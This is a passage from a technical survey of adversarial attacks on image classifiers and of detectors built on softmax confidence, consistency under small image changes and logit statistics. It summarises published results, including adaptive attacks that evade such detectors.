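An attacker who uses a patch accepts a visible change, so the objective usually doesn't limit the size of the change. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) trained patches to maximise the average log-probability of a chosen class over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. In one demonstration, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed a printed sticker on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

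Such demonstrations don't show how confident the network is on a typical patched image. The training objective gives a reason to expect confidence to vary between images. Raising the target's probability on one photograph from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.3 to its log-probability, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1. Training therefore gains more from photographs where the patch doesn't yet fool the network than from those where it already works well.

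In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) trained adversarial patches that each covered about 2% of the image. They stopped training a patch when the target class had reached a probability of at least 0.9 on 30 images in a row. They then tested patches for 14 target classes by placing them in the corner of 100 photographs that had not been used in training.

| Pixel values in the patch | Network predicts the target | Target has a confidence of at least 0.9 |
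| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid colours only | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| Any value | 89% | 43% |

With valid colours, only 38% of the successful attacks reached a confidence of 0.9. A detector that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs would probably accept most of those images. It might reject some of the other 62%, but the published figures don't break down their confidence scores any further.

The attacker chooses the target confidence, as with κ. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) used a target confidence of 90% to make a set of toaster patches for a ResNet-50. Another attacker could choose 60% or 99%, if the patch can achieve it, and the detection task would be different.

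Where a patch is placed also affects whether it fools the classifier. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved ready-made patches across ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels. One 50-by-50-pixel patch fooled a ResNet-50 on 39% of images when they placed it at random, but 84% of images had at least one position where it worked.

They also measured the largest fall in the true class's confidence over all positions. It averaged 0.62 and 0.71 for two patches of that size, and 0.45 and 0.48 when the patches were 10 pixels wide. These figures don't give the confidence in the wrong answer. If the true class falls from 0.80 to 0.10, the remaining 0.90 may belong to one wrong class or be spread over 999. But the dataset records the predicted class and its confidence at every position, so other researchers could calculate how well MSP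 detects the patches.

The closest result is Lorenz and colleagues' AUROC of 0.22 for masked PGD on ImageNet. However, they fitted each altered rectangle to a single photograph. A printed patch has to work on many scenes, so it may produce mistakes with lower confidence.

### Which settings a result needs

Confidence may be low under one attack but not under another. Results may not be comparable even when the attacks have the same name and budget. Lorenz et al. and Capelli et al. both tested MSP on CIFAR-100, using convolutional networks with 77% accuracy and PGD with a budget of 8/255.

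| Attack on CIFAR-100 | AUROC of MSP, Lorenz and colleagues | AUROC of MSP, Capelli and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| DeepFool | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The researchers used different networks and software for these attacks. DeepFool changed the label of every image in Lorenz and colleagues' test, but only 82% of the images in Capelli and colleagues' test. Capelli and colleagues also counted an attacked image only if the network had labelled the original correctly and the attack had changed that label. Any of these differences could affect the AUROC, and the published figures don't show how much each one does.

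A usable report has to give the attack's objective, its budget or κ, the number of steps, the success rate, and the rule for including images. With those details, others can check a claim such as "confidence is low under Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0", but nobody should extend it to κ = 10.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, recommends maximum-confidence attacks for assessing a classifier's security and minimal changes to the input for studying its sensitivity. It also recommends plotting an attack's success against its strength. Detector tests could similarly plot AUROC against κ or ε. Averaging over attacks is less informative, because an attacker can choose the ones a detector handles worst. MSP's four results on VGG16 average 0.73, but it scored 0.96 on two attacks and about 0.50 on the other two.

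## A 2026 test of consistency under small changes against softmax confidence

A PGD attack can make a network very confident in a wrong label, but that label may still change when someone blurs or recompresses the image. A consistency score measures such changes by altering the input slightly, running the network again and recording how much the answer changes. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh investigated when such a score adds anything to the softmax output for the original input. It added almost nothing on ordinary images and helped mainly where noise or an attack had inflated the confidence.

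### Feature squeezing

The idea is older than the attribution-based confidence (ABC) metric. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplified each image in several ways and compared the network's output before and after. They used three kinds of simplification, which they call squeezers:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With one bit, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and the rest become 1, so an attack that raises a pixel from 0.10 to 0.40 has no effect.
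- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated altered pixels.
- Non-local means replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches from elsewhere in the image.

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of softmax probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2. If squeezing changes the probabilities of cat and dog from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.20, 0.80), the score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The detector takes the largest score across the squeezers and flags the image if it exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary images alone, so they needed no examples of attacks.

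The best combinations caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false alarms on 4%, 5% and 8% of ordinary images. Xu and colleagues had tuned the attacks for high confidence where they could, so many of the adversarial images were harder to detect than ones just past a decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 images from the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner had an average confidence above 97%, and the detector caught all of them. It caught only 55% of BIM and 21% of FGSM images, though each of these rates comes from about 50 images. Xu and colleagues suspect that these older attacks make larger changes, which squeezing doesn't remove.

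They also ran an adaptive attack on MNIST, which other researchers had designed against an earlier version of the detector. It fooled both the classifier and the detector on 68% of images when it could change pixels without limit, but many of the altered images were unrecognisable. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, it succeeded on 1%. Randomly varying the rounding threshold cut the unlimited attack's success rate to 17%, but an attacker who accounted for three different thresholds raised it to about 47%.

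### Six operators and one score

Kalita and Singh used six mild changes, or operators. The table shows how often each one changed the label given by a group of convolutional networks. OCTMNIST is a set of small retinal scans.

| Operator | Setting | Labels changed, CIFAR-10 | Labels changed, OCTMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 2 degrees | 9.8% | 0% |
| Brightness | 10% higher | 2.8% | 3.7% |
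| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.01 | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Contrast | 10% higher | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Blur | 3 by 3 pixels | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | quality 75 | 21.7% | 2.3% |

The rotation was too small to alter any OCTMNIST image, so only five operators had any effect on that dataset. A vision-language model classified 360 altered photographs and 60 originals as a rough check that the operators leave the subject recognisable. It assigned every image its original class, but no person repeated the check.

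Two measurements go into the score. Label stability (LS) is the share of the six copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation (CD) is the average absolute change in the highest softmax probability. The consistency score (CS) gives them equal weight:

CS = ½ · LS + ½ · (1 − CD)

For example, suppose an image has a confidence of 0.90 and its six copies score 0.88, 0.91, 0.85, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. Only the last copy gets a different label, so LS is 5/6, or 0.83. Confidence changes by an average of 0.08, so CS is 0.88.

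CD can be zero even when the network changes its answer, for example when its prediction for a copy goes from "cat" at 0.90 to "dog" at 0.90. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions of CD and several weights. The best version raised the average AUROC for detecting mistakes from 0.819 to 0.833, still well below MSP's 0.876.

### The 201 evaluations

The experiments used CIFAR-10, OCTMNIST, a set of scene photographs and STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes. Each setting had three random seeds, which gives 201 evaluations:

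- 48 used four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. Kalita and Singh froze them and trained only a new last layer for each dataset.
- 36 used three vision transformers, adapted in the same way.
- 42 used 14 networks that other people had trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10.
- 39 used a mixed collection of 13 networks with new last layers for CIFAR-10.
- 36 used ensembles of five last layers on one frozen network.

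Before running the adversarial and out-of-distribution experiments, Kalita and Singh wrote down five predictions:

1. Consistency scores will beat MSP and the logit margin at detecting attacked images and the errors that attacks cause.
2. They will not beat energy or the Mahalanobis score on far-OOD images.
3. They will not beat MSP on near-OOD images.
4. No consistency-type score will beat MSP at detecting errors on clean images.
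5. CS will fail to expose badly trained last layers, but at least one other definition of CD will expose them.

Fixing predictions in advance stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. This is a stronger safeguard for the first three than for the last two, which don't depend on the experiments that hadn't yet been run.

### Why a label flip needs a small margin

Kalita and Singh explain their results with an inequality that holds for any classifier and any change to the input. Let z be the logits for the original input, z′ the logits after the change, and Δ = z′ − z the displacement. Let y be the original label and γ its logit margin. The claim is that the label can flip only if

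γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the displacement, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The proof takes four steps:

1. If the label flips, some other class j has caught up with y, so z′_j ≥ z′_y. Writing each new logit as the old one plus its displacement gives z_j + Δ_j ≥ z_y + Δ_y.
2. Rearranging gives z_y − z_j ≤ Δ_j − Δ_y. The left side is at least γ, because γ is the gap to the closest rival and j can't be closer than that.
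3. So γ ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_y|.
4. For any two numbers a and b, (a − b)² ≥ 0, and therefore (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). Using this with |Δ_j| and |Δ_y| gives |Δ_j| + |Δ_y| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_j² + Δ_y²). The last square root is at most ‖Δ‖, which includes every class.

For the logits (4, 1, 0), the margin is 3, so no displacement shorter than 3/√2, or about 2.12, can flip the label. The displacement (−1.5, 1.5, 0) has exactly that length and ties the top two logits at 2.5, so the constant √2 can't be smaller. A long displacement doesn't guarantee a flip, since adding 3 to every logit gives a displacement of length 5.2 and leaves the label unchanged.

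### The redundancy condition

The network computes the margin from the original image, so the six altered copies add only the displacements. Consistency can therefore help find mistakes only if the displacements differ between right and wrong answers with the same original logits.

Suppose two images both have the logits (4, 1, 0), but the network has labelled one correctly and the other incorrectly. MSP and the margin can't separate them. If the operators typically shift both images' logits in the same way, consistency can't either. If the mislabelled image's logits usually move further, its label will flip more often, and CS will provide information that MSP and the margin don't.

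Kalita and Singh state this as a theorem. If displacement and correctness are independent once the original logits are known, no score built from the logits, LS and CD can have a higher AUROC than the probability of being correct given the logits alone. MSP only approximates that probability, so it won't necessarily beat CS even when the theorem applies. A combined score could also outperform MSP just by making better use of the original logits.

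To see whether the condition roughly holds, they sorted the images in each of the 84 runs with frozen convolutional networks and transformers into ten bins by margin. Within each bin, they measured how well the average size of the displacement separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.515, and above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability did slightly better, at 0.535. Margins still vary within a bin, which may explain part of that small advantage.

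The test is narrower than the theorem because it fixes only the margin, not all the logits, and because it measures the size of the displacement but not its direction. The result for label stability (LS) partly addresses the second limitation, since direction affects whether a label flips. Adding displacement and LS to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.003.

### Detecting mistakes on clean images

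CS detected mistakes less well than MSP in every family of networks, as the bin test would suggest. The table gives AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers.

| Networks | MSP | Logit margin | CS | LS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
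| Mixed collection | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Last-layer ensembles | 0.851 | not given | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The difference of 0.057 for the frozen convolutional networks has a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073. The difference was only 0.016 for the fully trained networks, but CS still did worse than MSP in 39 of those 42 runs. CS also needed seven passes through the network for each image instead of one, and it ran 8 to 15 times slower.

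A consistency score would be most valuable for catching confident mistakes, so Kalita and Singh looked separately at predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90. On these, LS had an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than guessing, while CS reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773. Each run had only about 15 such mistakes, but the three scores ranked in the same order as on the full data.

One method that used altered copies did beat MSP, contrary to the fourth prediction. It averages the softmax outputs over mirrored and slightly shifted versions of the image and takes the highest average probability as the score. It scored 0.939 on the fully trained networks, against 0.920 for MSP, but only matched MSP on the mixed collection. Extra passes can therefore help on clean images. According to Kalita and Singh, averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities, while disagreement between copies is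 a noisier measure of the same uncertainty.

The fifth prediction was partly right. A last layer trained for only 50 steps had an accuracy of 79% but an average confidence of 26%. Its confidence was so close to uniform that the operators hardly changed it, and its average CS was 0.945, about the same as for the fully trained layer. None of the other definitions of CD exposed this underconfidence, though they did expose layers that randomly switched off units at test time.

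### A certificate against flips

The inequality also gives a way to predict from the margin alone that none of the six operators will change a label. An operator of the system calibrates it once, on images that need no labels:

1. Apply the six operators to each calibration image and record R, which is √2 times the largest of the six displacements.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate β and find a threshold q that about a share β of the R values exceed. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, q is the 951st smallest value.
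3. Certify a new image if its margin is above q.

If the prediction for a certified image flips, then by the inequality its R must be at least its margin, and so larger than q. R exceeds q with probability at most β when the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. The certificate takes one pass per new image.

None of the 84 runs with frozen networks exceeded the permitted rate. With β = 0.05, the certificate covered 23% of images on average, and 0.02% of images were both certified and flipped.

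The guarantee is weaker than this record because it limits only the share of all images that are certified and also have their labels flip. On CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images were certified for the convolutional networks, so a 5% limit would have held even if every certified label had flipped. Coverage was highest for transformers on STL-10, at 63.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, coverage fell below 1%.

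A certificate covers only these six operators at these strengths, and a stable label can still be wrong. Of the certified labels, 98.9% were right, compared with 82.6% of the others. One would expect such a gap from any rule that selects images with large margins.

### Noise, blur and unseen corruptions

Kalita and Singh expected the redundancy condition to fail when something distorts the original logits. They tested the 14 fully trained networks on 19 kinds of corruption. Across all 19, CS had an AUROC of 0.828 for detecting mistakes, and MSP had 0.835. CS beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise but was worse by about 0.04 on blurred images.

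The networks were also most overconfident on noisy images, where their average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blur was the most useful single operator on these images. A score based on blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. As in feature squeezing, blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterwards was probably caused by the noise.

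The next experiment used a model that combined consistency with confidence. The table shows how much the model's AUROC on noisy images gained from consistency, depending on the labelled data used for fitting.

| Labelled data used for fitting | Gain on noisy images |
| --- | --- |
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
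| Other corruptions, but no noise | +0.002 |

On blurred images, a model fitted on other families of corruption did 0.046 worse with consistency than without it. Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. That is slightly too strong, because in their own data plain CS, which needs no fitting, still beat the margin on noise. An operator who knows that a camera produces noisy images could use CS, or the blur score, without any labels. But this is risky for an operator who doesn't know which corruption to expect, because either score makes detection worse on blurred images.

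Stronger operators didn't help either. As Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six from level 1 to level 5, the AUROC of CS on clean images fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

CS also gave poor estimates of accuracy on whole datasets. The test used average thresholded confidence, which counts the images that score below a threshold, to estimate accuracy on unlabelled corrupted images. The estimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points with MSP and 12.4 with CS. Plain average confidence was off by 9.1 points.

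Across the 13 networks, average CS on clean images had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how much better a network did under corruption than its clean accuracy would predict. Most of this correlation came from one badly calibrated network. When Kalita and Singh removed it and refitted the relationship, the correlation fell to 0.19.

### PGD, house numbers and CIFAR-100

The adversarial test used a non-adaptive, ten-step PGD attack on the 14 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives AUROCs for separating clean images from attacked or unfamiliar ones. Embedding drift is how far the pre-logit features move under the six operators.

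| Inputs to detect | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | CS | CS, noise operator only | LS | Embedding drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.723 | 0.829 | 0.583 | 0.761 | 0.914 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 0.774 | 0.936 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.875 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.709 | 0.888 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.841 | 0.910 | 0.684 | 0.768 |
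| CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.725 | 0.811 |

CS beat MSP and the margin in all 42 runs at every budget, as predicted. CS became less effective as the budget grew, probably because a larger budget lets PGD push the image further past the decision boundary, where small changes no longer move it back across. The Mahalanobis score improved over the same range.

Embedding drift was better than both at every budget. It uses the same altered copies as CS but measures the features instead of the label and its probability. This suggests that CS discards much of the information the copies contain about an attack.

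The very low AUROCs for MSP mean that it was usually higher on attacked images than on clean ones, so it still carried information about the attack. A detector that rejected the *most* confident images, like an upper limit on the maximum logit, would have an AUROC of 0.977 at 8/255, higher than any in the table. At 2/255 its AUROC would be only 0.63, lower than that of CS, and it would reject the wrong images on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

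CS detected SVHN images less well than energy, Mahalanobis and MSP did, and CIFAR-100 images less well than MSP did, which confirmed the second and third predictions. Nobody had predicted that the noise operator, used alone, would detect SVHN better than MSP in 39 of 42 runs but rank PGD images at 8/255 almost as badly as MSP did. Faint noise doesn't undo an attack the way blur or compression can. The choice of operator can therefore matter more than the decision to measure consistency.

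Results on larger images were much weaker. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) built a detector for ImageNet networks from energy, consistency and a measure of how close the features are to a decision boundary. Their consistency score compares the softmax output for an image with the outputs for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy. Against PGD at 4/255, this score had an AUROC of 0.65 on a ResNet-50 but only 0.49 to 0.54 on three other networks. Checking only whether the label changed gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.53, close to guessing, for all ten attacks on the two transformers tested this way.

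These figures are compatible with Kalita and Singh's account. PGD had brought the energy score down to 0.50 only on the ResNet-50, and on the other three networks energy still worked better than consistency. Mirroring and cropping also don't smooth away small pixel changes. Gursoy and Mansard found a similar pattern for their boundary measure, which gave mostly the same information as softmax confidence on clean images but added information under attack.

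### An attack on the consistency score

Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker knowledge of the detector. The adaptive version of PGD maximises

loss for the true label − λ · instability

Instability is high when the network gives the six altered copies a different label or confidence than it currently gives the image. The weight λ sets how much the attacker prioritizes instability. The attack ran for 20 steps on four of the networks. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attacker computed gradients as if compression left the image unchanged.

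| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of CS, clean against attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At λ = 5 and a budget of 4/255, most attacked images scored as more trustworthy than clean ones on CS, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the label. Kalita and Singh see this as a trade-off in which this attacker can rarely make the label both wrong and stable.

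The 0.09 should be reported with the attack's success rate, because it seems to describe mostly images on which the attack failed. An image that becomes more stable but keeps its correct label does no harm. A more useful figure would be the share of images that get a wrong label and also pass the detector at a fixed threshold. That share can't be higher than 6% here, but it could be much larger at λ = 1, because 70% of the attacks worked and the detector was only moderately better than guessing.

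The trade-off may also depend on the order of this attacker's steps. The correct label is usually stable at the start, so a heavy penalty on instability tends to keep the image from changing much. An attacker could instead change the image until the classifier mislabels it, then make the wrong label stable.

Gursoy and Mansard tried more weights against their own detector and did measure the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this share was 15% to 24% with the largest weight. With smaller weights that favoured fooling the classifier, it rose to between 86% and 99%, depending on the network. The two groups scale their weights differently, so these results don't show which λ would work best against CS, but they do show how misleading a test with only a heavy penalty can be. Kalita and Singh tested one objective with three weights and don't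 claim that CS is robust to attacks.

### Labels that are stable and wrong

On OCTMNIST, consistency was high although the networks were often wrong. A frozen ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 63% and an average CS of 0.93. One reason was that only 8% of the training scans showed drusen, a type of deposit in the eye, while the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. The network correctly labelled only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as its other labels.

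Correcting the logits for the change in class frequencies reduced the average gap between accuracy and consistency on this dataset by about 40%. Kalita and Singh also produced the effect deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from CIFAR-10's training data. A network trained on the reduced data recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but its labels for those images stayed the same under 82% of the small changes.

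### What this means for ABC

Kalita and Singh did not test ABC, and their results can't be assumed to apply to it. ABC preferentially resets the features with the highest attributions, often to black, whereas CS applies the same six mild changes to every image, regardless of which features the network relied on.

The flip inequality still applies, because it holds for any change to the input. In ABC, an altered copy can lose its label only if the reset moves the logits by at least the margin divided by √2. On clean images, ABC can therefore improve on the original logits only if resetting influential features moves the logits of wrong answers differently from those of right answers that had the same logits. Jha and colleagues expect this difference because they think wrong labels often depend on a few features. Kalita and Singh found no such difference for untargeted changes, so the expectation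 needs testing, for example by grouping images by margin and measuring how well ABC separates right answers from wrong ones within each group.

The result of such a test is hard to predict. Targeted resets might expose weaknesses that a slight rotation misses. But CS got worse as its operators got stronger, and ABC's resets can be far more drastic, so they may also destroy the evidence for correct labels.

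The evidence is more encouraging for adversarial inputs. The PGD results make it plausible that ABC would also fall where MSP rises, and the curves published by Jha and colleagues suggest the same. But the noise operator failed, which shows that not every change exposes an attack. For any detector that needs many passes per image, embedding drift is also a harder baseline to beat than MSP.

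## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker who knows that a detector measures embedding drift can look for inputs that the classifier mislabels but that cause little drift. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that anyone who proposes a defence should attempt such an adaptive attack once the defence is complete.

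A non-adaptive test shows only that a detector can distinguish ordinary images from those that one attack produces. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted images has almost 3,800 digits. PGD finds a few of these images, which tend to resemble one another because PGD maximises the same loss each time. An attacker needs only one misclassified image that the detector accepts, and a detector that rejects 99% of the images PGD finds may still accept other misclassified ones.

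Even the result for the most successful single attack can overstate how well a detector works. Suppose two attacks each get past the detector on a different half of the images. An attacker who tries both always succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore suggests scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They used the L2 version of their own attack, always aiming for a chosen wrong label, and considered three kinds of attacker:

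- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector, so the attack is non-adaptive.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has both the classifier and the detector, including all their parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designer trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

The table summarises the results for the first two. "Larger change" compares the average L2 change with the one needed against an unprotected network. Several detectors use principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies most.

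| What the detector uses | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An extra class for adversarial images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | Always evaded, with a 10% larger change on MNIST |
| A separate network that examines the image | Similar | Always evaded, with a change about 10% larger |
| A separate network that examines inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, with a 34% larger change |
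| Principal components of the pixels | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| A classifier limited to the main principal components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms, in its first stage | Not needed |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
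| Density of training features around the input | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, with an 86% larger change |
| Variation in the output under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, with an 80% larger change on MNIST and about five times the change on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | Undid 80% of attacks at κ = 0 | Evaded with no larger change |

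Some detectors failed even against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. The detectors' designers had mostly tested them on weaker attacks such as FGSM. For example, the detector that examines inner layers caught 99% of those weaker attacks.

A detector's success on MNIST could also come from a quirk of the dataset. The border pixels of a handwritten digit are almost always exactly black, while attacks usually brighten them slightly. The detector based on principal components of the pixels detected this difference. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and an attacker who knows about the detector can leave the border pixels of MNIST images unchanged. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of attacked images had a higher density than the originals.

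Dropout was the only defence that Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken. Their first adaptive attack on it failed because the objective was hard to optimise, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. An attack with a different objective succeeded 98% of the time. A failed adaptive attack is therefore only weak evidence that a detector is secure, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the attacker tried.

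Keeping the detector secret didn't help much either. Attackers without access to it can train their own copy of the defence on other data and attack that copy. Against the extra-class detector on MNIST, this succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an unprotected network, and needed a change to the input only 4% larger. Against dropout, it succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with a 15% larger change.

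### A test based on logits under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that compares an image's logits with those of noisy copies. They argued that adversarial changes are fragile, so that noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back towards the true class. For a predicted label y and any other class i, the test computes

drop = (z_y − z_i for the image) − (average of z_y − z_i over noisy copies)

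It then standardises the result using ordinary images and flags the input if the drop is too large for any class i. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a threshold of 2.

| Image | Lead of predicted label | Average lead under noise | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| PGD | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| Attack that imitates ordinary logits | 6 | 5 | 1 |

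Roth and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD images at a budget of 8/255, with false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary images. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6% at 2/255, with false alarms on at most 1.9%. They also tried an attack that accounted for the noise by optimising the image's average loss over 100 noisy copies. Detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms, and they concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade the test.

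Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain why that attack was too weak in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Averaging over noise makes the wrong label more stable, but the attacker is still maximising the usual loss, so that label's lead before noise is added remains abnormally large. Noise can then reduce the lead sharply even if the label never changes. To succeed, an attack must make the classifier predict a wrong label with about the same confidence and stability under noise as an ordinary correct one.

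They therefore made the attacked image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the test caught only 17% of the images. A version of the test with ten sources of noise caught 10%. When the attack also accounted for the noise, detection fell to 0%. Evading the detector did not require raising the 8/255 limit on changes to the image.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently reached nearly the same result. Their "logit mimicry" attack pushes an image's logits toward the average logits of ordinary images from the wrong class that the attacker has chosen, both with and without noise. They also replaced the statistical test with a small neural network that receives the same logits. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at one noise level and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

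| Attack | Statistical test | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same loss, averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Both detectors flagged mimicry images less often than ordinary ones, probably because the attack targets a class average, which is more typical than most real images of that class.

Retraining the detector didn't solve the problem. After training on mimicry images, the neural network detector caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker targeted the new detector. Hosseini and colleagues then alternated between attacking and retraining for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images but only 2.9% of those from a fresh adaptive attack. They conclude that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial examples. Tests on one network, one dataset and one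 detector design can't prove so general a claim, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes another such detector.

Roth's test was one of 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, all from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the designers had run their own adaptive attacks, yet the researchers got past every defence using known techniques, though no single attack worked on all 13. The researchers argue only that the original evaluations were too weak to support the claims made for the defences, not that the underlying ideas are worthless.

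### A detector implies a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt very strong detection results. Its theorem applies to a classifier that can also reject an input. Such a classifier is robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the original with the right label and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε.

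Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Take ε = 8, and suppose the attacker has moved an image x by at most 4, to x′. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all the inputs within 4 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The proof has three parts:

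1. If the detector accepts x′, its label is right, because x′ is within 8 of x.
2. If it rejects x′, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within 4 of x′ and the detector accepts x.
3. Any accepted input that the search finds is within 4 + 4 = 8 of x, so its label must also be right.

The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently.

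The search in step 2 may take impossibly long for a neural network, so the construction has little practical use as a classifier, but it is useful for checking published claims. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any that researchers have built, either the detector's designers have made a major breakthrough without noticing or the results are too optimistic.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, and 12 implied a classifier better than the best available at the time. He estimated each detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its classification errors, false alarms and missed attacks from 100%. For Raghuram and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, leaving 56%.

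| Detector | Data and budget ε | Robust accuracy implied by the claim | Best classifier at ε/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
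| Jha and colleagues (masking, before ABC) | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Many of these claims came from fixed attacks, which Tramèr treats as an estimate of the worst case. Tramèr does not contradict designers who claimed only to detect those particular attacks. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, aimed at detectors that compare an input with its nearest neighbours in feature space. However, on MNIST they allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that much freedom can often replace one digit with another, so Tramèr concludes that their attack was far from the worst case.

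Two detectors passed the check. One was Roth's test, but an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to 0%, so passing is not evidence of security. The other, the masking detector that led to the attribution-based confidence (ABC) metric, passed because the claim made for it was modest.

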